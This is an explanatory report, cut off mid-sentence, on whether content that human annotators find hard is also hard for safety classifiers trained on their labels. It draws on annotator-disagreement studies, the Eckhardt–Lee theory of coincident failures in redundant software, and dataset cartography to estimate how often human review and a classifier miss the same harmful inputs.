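# Whether items that are hard for human annotators are also hard for classifiers trained on their labels

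## What makes an item hard for a person or for a classifier

A safety classifier is a program that reads an item, such as a social media post or a chatbot's answer, and returns the probability that it breaks a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. It learns the rule from examples that people have labeled. In many systems, people also review some of the items the classifier handles. Their review helps most when they catch the classifier's mistakes, so it adds little if they get the same items wrong.

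Most of the research on whether items that are hard for people are also hard for classifiers comes from natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text. The field's terms can be confusing. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, point out that earlier work often conflates disagreement among annotators (the people who supply labels), uncertainty in the data, and the difficulty of the item itself.

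### One post, from collection to output

"Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" is a tweet that Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, give as an example of a post that split its annotators. (They changed the wording of their examples slightly so that nobody could trace the authors.)

They collected English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter, and drew 400,000 of them at random. Before paying anyone to label, they ran five slightly different classifiers on this pool, then picked equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers voted 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. A borderline tweet was therefore far more likely to be selected than a clear-cut one. Favoring hard cases in this way is not unusual. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which presents a classifier for harmful prompts and chatbot responses, used an early version of the model to choose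 later examples and gave priority to those that were hardest for it. Labeled data can thus contain a much larger share of hard cases than ordinary traffic does.

Five US native speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each tweet "offensive" or "not offensive". To catch careless work, the researchers put one tweet with a known answer into every batch of five. They discarded a batch if the worker misjudged that tweet, and dropped workers whose accuracy on the known answers fell below 70 percent. Three workers judged the Fox News post "not offensive" and two judged it "offensive".

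Researchers take a majority vote, and the winning label becomes the reference label against which they score the classifier. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call such a label "silver", in contrast to the "gold" label that an expert often supplies. In the training data, the Fox News post's label then counts the same as the label for "What a great day to be alive", which all five workers passed.

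Training adjusts the classifier's weights so that it assigns more probability to the reference labels. The trained classifier might then assign a post like this one a probability of 0.55 for "not offensive" and 0.45 for "offensive". A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns those probabilities into a decision.

Some researchers skip the majority vote and train on soft labels, which keep the vote shares. The target for the Fox News post is then 0.6 for "not offensive" and 0.4 for "offensive", instead of 1 and 0. Under the usual training objective, the loss on a hard label keeps falling as the classifier's probability for "not offensive" approaches 1, while the loss on the soft label starts to rise once that probability passes 0.6.

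### Labelers and reviewers

The five workers are labelers. They judge items before training, and the classifier learns from their votes. Reviewers judge items after training. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a reviewer as a human expert who decides whether items in a queue violate a policy. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human review team.

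Labelers and reviewers may differ in training, pay and the rules they work from, so evidence about crowdworkers does not necessarily apply to a professional review team. The same people may also do both jobs, as at Meta, which uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Any habit the reviewers share then goes directly into the classifier's training data, so the reviewers and the classifier are not independent checks.

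The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that language models took over roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025 and that they learn from human reviewers' past decisions. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees describe remaining teams with as little as half their former staff. Meta replies that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. That comparison needs reference labels from someone other than the people and models being compared, or it measures little more than agreement with whoever supplied the labels.

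### Measuring disagreement

Two measures of annotator disagreement are common. The minority share is the fraction of votes that did not go to the winning label. Entropy uses the whole distribution of votes. If $p_i$ is the share of votes for label $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is zero when everyone agrees and, with two labels, reaches 1 bit at an even split. The table gives both measures for each split of five votes, with the frequency of that split in the data of Leonardelli and colleagues. The last column is their estimate of the frequency in the 400,000 tweets before they selected any.

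| Votes | Minority share | Entropy (bits) | Labeled tweets | Whole pool (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 69% |
| 4–1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 29% | 19% |
| 3–2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 28% | 12% |

With two possible labels, minority share and entropy always rank items in the same order, though most of the rise in entropy comes with the first dissenting vote. With three, the rankings can differ. Votes of 3–2–0 and 3–1–1 both have a minority share of 0.4, but the first has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the second 1.37, because in the second the two dissenters also disagree with each other.

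Five votes are also a small sample. If one in five annotators would call a post offensive, five drawn at random will all call it inoffensive about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and a majority will call it offensive about 6 percent of the time. So some of the unanimous posts in any such dataset are ones that a larger group of annotators would disagree about. *Granite Guardian* collected three labels per example, so the only possible votes are 3–0 and 2–1.

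### Why disagreement is not error

This report defines human difficulty as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator labels an item wrongly. Disagreement is a stand-in for it, but doesn't show whether the majority is right. If 10 percent of annotators get an item wrong, the votes split nine to one on average, and they split the same way if 90 percent get it wrong. Both measures of disagreement are the same in the two cases, but human difficulty is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, where majority vote will nearly always make the wrong answer the reference label.

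Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they misread the concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found such a misreading in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. Five raters with that habit would vote 5–0 for "unsafe" on such a conversation, even when the safety experts had labeled it safe.

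Careful annotators can also disagree because a rule is ambiguous. In an example from Oesterling and colleagues, a rule against "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language for educational purposes breaks it. Neither answer is wrong until someone amends the rule.

How much of a split comes from the rule is something one can test, by changing the rule and keeping the posts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The group that answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9 percent of the time on average. A second group, with detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech, reached 93.7 percent. The third group got the second group's question with only a short definition, and managed 72.5 percent, so the gain came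 from the detail and not from asking about criteria instead of feelings. Much of what looks like the difficulty of a post can therefore be a gap in the instructions. (The high figure shows that people applied the guidelines consistently. Whether the guidelines were any good is another matter.)

### Where the splits come from

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a linguist assign a likely cause of disagreement to each of 1,518 tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* on which annotators had split 3–2.

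Carelessness accounted for two of them. That number is low partly because the quality checks had already removed the careless workers, and there would presumably be more in a cheaper labeling project. Ambiguity in the text, such as sarcasm, metaphor or a rhetorical question, accounted for 302. Missing context accounted for 218. For example, "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" is impossible to judge without the rest of the thread. The remaining 996, about two thirds, were classed as subjectivity, which mostly means that people understand a post but disagree about whether it is harmful. Some read "2nd wave about to be a bitch" as an insult and some as a way of talking about a virus.

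These counts are less reliable than they look. A second linguist independently labeled 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first, and about 40 percent of all the tweets they studied fitted more than one cause. The linguists also knew nothing about the annotators, so they had to guess at personal bias from the topic of the tweet. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes the scheme for treating a fact about the annotator as a property of the text.

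Other classifications add causes outside both the text and the annotator. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on online toxicity, lists unclear task descriptions and randomness. Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that are too vague to settle a label from items that contain too little information to do so. Better instructions can fix the first problem, but the second will usually make an item hard for a classifier too, since it receives the same truncated text as the annotators.

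Asking annotators why they disagreed gives a similar result. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators answered several questions about each comment and then explained their disagreements. Their original answers were identical on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside differences where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation in which each side still considered the other's reading valid.

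How often people disagree also depends on what they have to decide. The labelers for *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for local forms of unsafe content, were unanimous on 95.5 percent of sentences when judging self-harm, but on only 52.9 percent when judging whether a sentence was safe or unsafe overall. Part of that gap is probably because few sentences involve self-harm. The rest fits the finding about thresholds, since each labeler has to decide how much harm makes a sentence unsafe.

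### Difficulty for a classifier

Classifier difficulty is the probability that a classifier trained by a given procedure gets an item wrong. The definition refers to a procedure rather than a single classifier because training involves chance, so two classifiers trained the same way may label the same item differently. Mickus and colleagues estimate a similar quantity by running a pool of models on each item and measuring the share that fail to produce the reference label.

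Researchers often replace it with one of two quantities that are easier to obtain. The first is confidence in the reference label, which is the probability the classifier gives to that label. Dataset cartography, a method that follows a classifier through training, averages this probability over epochs (full passes through the training data). The second is predictive uncertainty, which is how widely the classifier spreads its probability over all the labels. Researchers usually compute it with the same entropy formula they use for votes. Because the formula doesn't need a reference label, they can also use it on live traffic, which has none.

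An item can be hard for people but easy for a classifier, or the reverse. Three posts with invented outputs illustrate this: the Fox News tweet, a friendly greeting, and a post that uses an innocent-looking word as code for an ethnic slur.

| Post | Reference label | Probability of "not offensive" | Confidence in reference label | Predictive uncertainty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | not offensive | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
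| Greeting | not offensive | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Coded slur | offensive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The slur is as easy as the greeting when difficulty is measured by predictive uncertainty, because the classifier is certain about both, even though it gets the slur wrong. If reviewers see only the items on which the classifier is unsure, they will see the Fox News tweet, which it got right, and miss the slur. Misplaced certainty is common in practice. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers nine guard models, which are language models that screen the inputs and outputs of other language models, and finds on 12 benchmarks that they tend to be overconfident.

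Studies that compare people with classifiers mostly report a correlation between one measure for people and one for classifiers. Linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, while rank (Spearman) correlation measures only how closely the order of the items matches. For the three vote splits above, minority share and entropy have a rank correlation of 1 because they put the splits in the same order, but a linear correlation of 0.96 because the relationship between them is curved. Neither coefficient shows how many items both people and classifiers get wrong.

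The choice of reference label can hide those items. If labelers consistently mark a certain coded slur as "not offensive", the classifier learns to do the same, and its error is scored as correct because it matches the majority label. Detecting the error requires an answer from outside the labeling process.

If the items that are hard for people are also hard for the classifier, human review and the classifier are correlated checks. The share of harmful inputs that both miss (joint misses) will then be higher than the product of their two miss rates.

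## How shared difficulty makes two checks miss the same inputs

In the 1980s, engineers who needed very reliable software tried having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions together. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed that both will fail together more often than this, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to program for than others.

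Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use "difficulty" to mean the proportion of programmers whose version of a program would fail on a given input. This is the same idea as classifier difficulty, with separately written programs in place of separately trained classifiers. If one version fails, the input was probably difficult, so a second version is more likely to fail too.

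Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability $0.5(0.4)^2 + 0.5(0.6)^2 = 0.26$, rather than 0.25. The increase comes from the shared condition, since neither coin affects the other.

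Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications. The dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs, not from how high it is. If every input causes 30 percent of programs to fail, two programs will both fail on 9 percent of inputs. That rate is high, but it equals the product of their individual failure rates, so the failures are independent.

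In the best-known experiment on this, from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Littlewood and colleagues recount that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. But systems that took a majority vote of three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. So a second check can be well worth having even when it misses some of the same inputs as the first.

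In the original model all the programmers come from one population, so each input has only one difficulty. That doesn't suit a person and a classifier, which may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. They found that two such versions could, in theory, fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

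### Deriving the formula

Suppose a person and a classifier both check every harmful input, and either can block it. (Reviewers who see only what the classifier sends them can't catch the harmful inputs it passes.) Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the human check misses harmful input $x$, and $m(x)$ the chance that the classifier misses it. If reviewers make the same kinds of mistakes as annotators, these are human and classifier difficulty restricted to harmful inputs.

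Start with a single input. If the person and the classifier err independently on that input, then

$$P(\text{both miss } x) = h(x)\,m(x).$$

Next, average over the harmful inputs that actually arrive. If $q(x)$ is the share of harmful traffic that consists of input $x$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x q(x)\,h(x)\,m(x) = E[h(x)m(x)].$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so $\mathrm{Cov}(h,m) = E[h(x)m(x)] - E[h]E[m]$. Rearranging gives

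$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[h]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,m).$$

The first term is the product of the two overall miss rates. The second corrects for overlap. It is positive if people and the classifier tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

If $h$ and $m$ are the same function, the covariance is the variance of $h$, which is never negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes identical difficulty as the worst case, other things being equal.

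### An example with two groups of inputs

Suppose that people miss 5 percent of harmful inputs and the classifier misses 10 percent. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that both miss 0.5 percent. The table shows the actual figure for two invented cases with the same overall rates. People and the classifier struggle with the same tenth of inputs in the first case, and with different tenths in the second.

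| Case | Harmful inputs | Share | People miss | Classifier misses | Contribution to joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same hard tenth | Easy for both | 90% | 2% | 4% | 0.072% |
| Same hard tenth | Hard for both | 10% | 32% | 64% | 2.048% |
| **Total** | | | **5%** | **10%** | **2.12%** |
| Separate hard tenths | Easy for both | 80% | 2% | 4% | 0.064% |
| Separate hard tenths | Hard for people | 10% | 32% | 4% | 0.128% |
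| Separate hard tenths | Hard for the classifier | 10% | 2% | 64% | 0.128% |
| **Total** | | | **5%** | **10%** | **0.32%** |

Out of 100,000 harmful inputs, 2,120 get past both checks in the first case and 320 in the second. If the checks' misses were independent, 500 would get past both. The overall miss rates don't distinguish the two cases.

In the first case, the hard tenth accounts for 97 percent of the joint misses. It also accounts for 64 percent of the inputs that people miss, so the classifier misses 42 percent of those inputs, compared with 10 percent of all inputs.

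The example also shows that the more accurate second check isn't always the better one. Suppose the second check is another reviewer who has the same difficulties as the first. This reviewer misses 5 percent of harmful inputs, half as many as the classifier, and the two reviewers together miss 1.06 percent. That is less than the reviewer and classifier together miss in the first case, but over three times what they miss in the second. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the covariance formula to radiologists who use software to look for signs of cancer in breast X-rays. They wanted to find out when a designer should make the software's failures less like the radiologist's, even if that makes the software worse on its own.

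Two methods can have hard cases as different as those in the second half of the table. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyzes an experiment in which 27 students looked for faults in two railway signalling programs by reading the code, and 36 others did so by testing the programs. The researchers had planted eight faults in each program. In the second program, 81 percent of the readers and 28 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 15 percent of the readers and 94 percent of the testers missed another.

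The covariance for that program was −0.038. One reader and one tester together would miss an estimated 17.9 percent of its faults, compared with 21.7 percent under independence. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, and the pair would miss an estimated 19.9 percent, compared with 19.4 percent under independence. So the two methods overlapped slightly in the faults they missed in one program and tended to miss different faults in the other, although eight faults are too few to put much weight on either number. The joint rates also come from multiplying the two miss rates for each fault, which assumes that the methods miss a given fault independently.

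### Why a correlation isn't enough

The correlation that most studies report is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. To recover the covariance one has to multiply them back in:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,m) = \rho\,\sigma_h\,\sigma_m.$$

Here $\rho$ is the linear correlation between $h$ and $m$, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ measure how much each miss rate varies from input to input. The number of joint misses can therefore differ greatly even when the correlation is the same.

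In the first case above, the correlation between $h$ and $m$ is 1. Suppose instead that people miss 4 percent of the easy inputs and 14 percent of the hard ones, while the classifier misses 9 and 19 percent. The overall miss rates are still 5 and 10 percent and the correlation is still 1, but joint misses fall from 2.12 to 0.59 percent, slightly above the 0.5 percent that independence predicts. The perfect correlation adds few joint misses here because each miss rate is only 10 percentage points higher on hard inputs than on easy ones.

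A rank correlation is even less informative because it discards the size of the differences. Many published correlations relate annotator disagreement to predictive uncertainty, neither of which is a miss rate.

Another problem is that only harmful inputs can produce a joint miss, while most studies pool harmful and harmless items. Strigini and colleagues avoid this by counting only patients who have cancer. In a hypothetical dataset, 90 percent of the items are harmless. Among these, the same tenth is hard for both people and the classifier, and both often raise false alarms on it. Among the harmful items, a different tenth is hard for each. With the error rates in the table, the correlation over the whole dataset is 0.89, which looks like a serious overlap, but the joint miss rate is 0.32 percent, lower than independence predicts.

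If people and the classifier both make more mistakes on harmful items than on harmless ones, pooling the two groups can also produce a correlation between their mistakes, even when there is none among the harmful items.

The share of hard cases among harmful inputs also matters, since some datasets, like that of Leonardelli and colleagues, overrepresent them. If 30 percent of the inputs in a test set are hard, compared with 10 percent in ordinary traffic, and the miss rates are the same as in the first case, both checks will miss 6.2 percent of inputs instead of 2.12 percent. Yet the overlap will look milder, because 6.2 percent is only 2.6 times what independence predicts for the test set, while 2.12 percent is more than four times what it predicts for ordinary traffic.

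People who want to get harmful content past both checks will try to send hard inputs. If everything they send comes from the shared hard tenth, 20 percent gets through. The two checks' misses are then independent in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, since all the inputs are equally hard, but the share of inputs that gets past both is about ten times that in ordinary traffic. Passing a statistical test of independence therefore doesn't guarantee that two checks are good enough.

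Even the table simplifies, because it treats all the inputs in a group as equally hard. The railway researchers estimated that two rounds of code reading would miss 24.4 percent of faults when they used the rate for each of their 16 faults, but 20.7 percent when they sorted the faults into two classes and used only the class averages. For one round of reading and one of testing, the grouping made almost no difference. Any study that reports the classifier's average error for 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 items calls for the same caution, since people and classifiers may also find the same items hard within each of those groups.

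### When errors depend on each other on a given input

The derivation assumed that, for a given input, whether the person misses it is independent of whether the classifier does. This is plausible if the reviewer didn't help label the training data and can't see the classifier's output. It can fail if the classifier was trained on the reviewer's own labels.

Suppose half of all reviewers recognize a coded slur, and each reviewer trains a classifier that exactly reproduces their judgments. Averaged over reviewers, $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ are both 0.5. If an independently chosen reviewer checks the classifier, both miss the slur 25 percent of the time, which matches the formula. If the reviewer who trained the classifier checks it, both miss the slur 50 percent of the time, because they always make the same mistake.

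To allow for this, the formula needs another term:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[h]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,m) + E[c(x)],$$

where $c(x)$ is the amount by which the true chance of a joint miss on input $x$ exceeds $h(x)m(x)$. For the slur, $c(x)$ is 0.25. If such slurs make up 2 percent of harmful inputs, they add 0.5 percentage points to the joint miss rate, as much as independence predicted in total for the example above.

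A new reviewer doesn't always help. If hardly anyone in the workforce recognizes the slur, a new reviewer will miss it too, and so will a classifier trained on anyone else's labels. Then $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ are both close to 1, and so is their product, so the errors almost always coincide even if they are independent on that input. The inherited error then shows up in the covariance, not in the extra term.

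Whether the overlap appears in the covariance or in the extra term depends on what one averages over. For one fixed, deterministic classifier, $m(x)$ is either 0 or 1. If $h(x)$ then describes the actual reviewers under their actual working conditions, the original formula is exact and the covariance contains all of the overlap. The extra term is needed when researchers measure human difficulty on one set of people and classifier difficulty on models trained elsewhere, then combine the results to predict how a particular team and its own classifier will do.

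The classifier's output can also influence reviewers. In the mammography case, the software marks suspicious areas on the X-ray. Its designers intended the marks only to suggest places to look, but Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would reliably judge the image independently of them. A reader might unintentionally take an unmarked area as clear. Similarly, a content reviewer who sees a low risk score next to a post could assume the post is harmless.

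Strigini and colleagues therefore also propose a model that doesn't need the assumption. It uses the reader's miss rate on the cases the machine missed. For a person and a classifier, this gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{classifier misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{classifier misses}).$$

In the example with a shared hard tenth, this is $0.10 \times 0.212$, whereas assuming independence would give $0.10 \times 0.05$. The equation holds whatever causes the overlap, but to use it, researchers must score people and classifiers on the same harmful inputs, against answers that came from neither.

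### Three routes to overlap

The overlap can come from the items themselves or from the labels, and which it is determines what would reduce it.

Some items, such as a tweet cut off from its thread, don't contain enough information for a person or a classifier to judge them. Supplying the rest of the thread might help, but adding annotators or improving the classifier won't. If the labeling rule is unclear, someone has to amend it.

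Noisy or scarce labels can make a classifier less reliable on the items that annotators find hard. An item can be clear to an expert and still be hard for the people who label it. If three annotators each have a 32 percent chance of misjudging an item, and they err independently, their majority vote is wrong 24 percent of the time. With a 2 percent chance each, it is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. So most of the wrong labels in the training data fall on the hard items, and the classifier learns least reliably there. Scarcity has a similar effect. If a slang term is new, few annotators know it and few training examples contain it. The overlap only requires the classifier to make more mistakes on the same items, even if its mistakes differ from the annotators'. Collecting more labels for those items should help, though sometimes slowly. Five annotators with a 32 percent chance of error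 still produce a wrong majority 19 percent of the time.

When most annotators misjudge an item in the same way, the classifier can learn the error as easily as anything else. Adding annotators makes the majority label for such an item more likely to be wrong. If each annotator has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65 percent of the time with three votes and 68 percent with five, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the number of votes grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in majority votes among programs, on inputs where more than half of the programs fail.

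Adding reviewers' decisions to the training data can strengthen this third route while improving the classifier's overall accuracy. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Experiments that change the labels but keep the items can help show how much of the overlap is copied from the labels.

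## Evidence from training dynamics: dataset cartography

Directly estimating how hard an item is for classifiers requires training many of them in the same way. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) proposed a substitute that needs only one training run. They record the probability the classifier assigns to each item's reference label throughout training, then check whether the items with low probabilities are ones that people disagree about.

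### How a data map works

After each epoch, the researchers record the probability that the classifier gives to an item's reference label. If this probability is $p_e$ after epoch $e$, and training lasts $E$ epochs, the item's confidence is the mean $\hat\mu$ and its variability is the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

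Take an item whose probabilities over three epochs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The deviations from it are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the average squared deviation is 0.06 and the variability is 0.24. An item that stays at 0.5 throughout has the same confidence but a variability of 0. (The order of the epochs makes no difference. An item that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 gets the same two numbers as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8.)

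A data map plots every item by these two numbers. Swayamdipta and colleagues distinguish three regions, shown here with invented probabilities.

| Region | Probabilities | Confidence | Variability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy-to-learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard-to-learn | 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

To compare the regions, researchers usually rank the items on one measure and take the top or bottom third, so an item's region depends on what else is in the dataset. The "hard-to-learn" third of an easy dataset can include many items that the classifier gets right.

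"Ambiguous" here means only that the probability the classifier gave the reference label varied a lot during training. WinoGrande, one of the mapped datasets, consists of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. One sentence in its ambiguous region says that Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship. A person can easily tell that it was Betty, but the reference label is Kayla. Another sentence says that Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, because one of them has to be at work at 10 am. The researchers thought either name was plausible, but this sentence is in the hard-to-learn region.

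The term "confidence" can also mislead because papers define it differently. *Dataset Cartography* uses the probability of the reference label, whereas *SOI Matters* (2025) describes its data maps as using the highest probability the model gives to any label. In the earlier example, the classifier called the coded slur "not offensive" with probability 0.98. If that probability held throughout training, the slur would be hard to learn by the first definition and easy to learn by the second.

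### Confidence and annotator agreement

For the comparison with people, Swayamdipta and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that annotators label by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in the development set has labels from five annotators. This set is normally kept out of training, but to place its pairs on a map, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on the training and development sets together.

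They then compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, breaking ties at random, and averaged the results over the five annotators. If "majority" means the most common label, this gives the following expected scores.

| Votes | Minority share | Entropy (bits) | Agreement with the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0–0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1–0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.37 | 0.6 |
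| 3–2–0 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 0 |

A 3–2 split scores lower than a 3–1–1 split because removing one of the three majority votes leaves a tie. Entropy ranks these two splits in the opposite order, so a study that used entropy might not have found exactly the same pattern.

Annotator agreement was high on average for pairs with high model confidence, and annotators often disagreed on pairs with low confidence. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

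The classifier was trained on only the winning label for each pair, so it can't have copied the vote shares. That makes the relationship more interesting than it would be for a classifier trained on soft labels. However, the researchers present it as a heatmap of averages, which shows the direction of the trend but not how closely individual items follow it. The development set also leaves out the most disputed pairs, which have no majority label, such as those that split 2–2–1. These pairs couldn't have appeared on the map anyway, since confidence is undefined without a reference label.

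Errors in the labels can also make confidence fall as agreement falls, even when every item is equally easy for the classifier. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier always gives the true one a probability of 0.9. On items that almost no annotator misjudges, its confidence in the reference label is 0.9. On the hard items in the earlier example, the majority of five annotators is wrong 19 percent of the time. The classifier gives those wrong labels a probability of only 0.1, so its average confidence on the hard items is about 0.75.

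### Finding mislabeled items

To see where label errors fall on a data map, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1 percent of WinoGrande's training items. They chose items from the easy-to-learn region so that a flip would be unlikely to correct a label that was already wrong. When they retrained the classifier, the flipped items moved toward low confidence, and some moved toward higher variability.

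They then trained a simple detector to identify flipped items from confidence alone, and it made no mistakes on a balanced test set of flipped and unflipped items. A detector that used only variability did much worse, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms) of 70 percent. But the test was easy, because a flipped label on an easy item contradicts the label the classifier would otherwise strongly predict. Real labeling errors may well fall on items where the classifier doesn't clearly favor any label.

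The researchers next ran the confidence detector on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 items in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. For each dataset, two of them relabeled 50 items that the detector had flagged and 50 that it had not, without seeing the original labels or the detector's verdicts. They judged 67 percent of the flagged WinoGrande items to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of the rest. For SNLI the figures were 76 and 4 percent. (The account of WinoGrande has a gap in it, because nobody can draw 50 different items from 31.)

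Low confidence is therefore good evidence of a problem with an item or its label, while high confidence is weaker evidence that there is none. If the SNLI percentages hold for the whole dataset, about 11,000 flagged items are mislabeled or ambiguous, but so are about 19,000 unflagged items. The estimate of 19,000 is based on about two items in a sample of 50, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

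### What "hard-to-learn" mixes together

The percentages combine mislabeled items with ambiguous ones, which have very different consequences for joint misses.

In one hard-to-learn SNLI pair, the first sentence is "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" and the second is "The pedestrians are outside." The reference label, "contradiction", is plainly a mistake. A moderation dataset could contain a similar mistake, such as a hateful post that careless annotators marked "not offensive". If the classifier gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.05, it gives "offensive" a probability of 0.95 and works as a second check, flagging the post that the annotators missed. The data map would still place this post among the hardest items.

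The sentence about Aaron and Samuel is different because it gives neither people nor the classifier good grounds for choosing. Both may miss a harmful post that is unclear in this way.

Inherited errors, like those on the coded slur, may not appear in the hard-to-learn region. A classifier can learn a consistent labeling mistake because, unlike random flips, it follows a pattern, so these posts can end up in the easy-to-learn region with high confidence and high agreement. A data map can therefore make the errors that matter most for joint misses look like the most reliably labeled items in the dataset.

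It is unclear how much of the hard-to-learn region is labeling error. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa-large classifier on only the hardest third of SNLI's training data. It scored 91.8 percent on the test set, slightly more than the 91.3 percent of a classifier trained on a random third, which would be surprising if most of the labels in the hardest third were wrong. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, tried the same thing with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model, and got 58.6 percent from the hardest third compared with 87.9 percent from a random third. They attribute the lower score partly to mislabeled items. Their project is small and deserves less weight, but the difference between the two studies suggests that the contents of the hardest third, or the harm its errors do, depend on the model.

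A training run doesn't provide the information needed to separate labeling errors from legitimate differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to VariErr, a dataset built to make this distinction, and finds that the item, the annotator and the context together affect both accuracy and disagreement. Standard models of label noise don't capture this structure.

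### Related difficulty scores

Data maps are one of several ways to score difficulty from a classifier's behavior. Mickus and colleagues compare eleven such scores with annotator disagreement, and three of them help clarify the problems above.

An older score counts forgetting events, the times during training when a classifier goes from getting an item right to getting it wrong. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018). The counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between training runs. When the researchers gave random labels to 20 percent of the photographs, those became the most forgotten, and all of them were forgotten at least once. But with the original labels, the most forgotten photographs tended to have unusual or ambiguous features. A high forgetting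 count, like low confidence, can therefore result from either a bad label or a difficult item.

Data maps have another weakness, which is that they score items the classifier is training on. A large classifier can memorize a label without learning anything that would help it with a similar item. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, avoid this by scoring held-out items. They train one classifier normally and another on the same labels with the text left blank, which can learn only how common each label is. The score for an item $x$ with reference label $y$, called pointwise V-information (PVI), is

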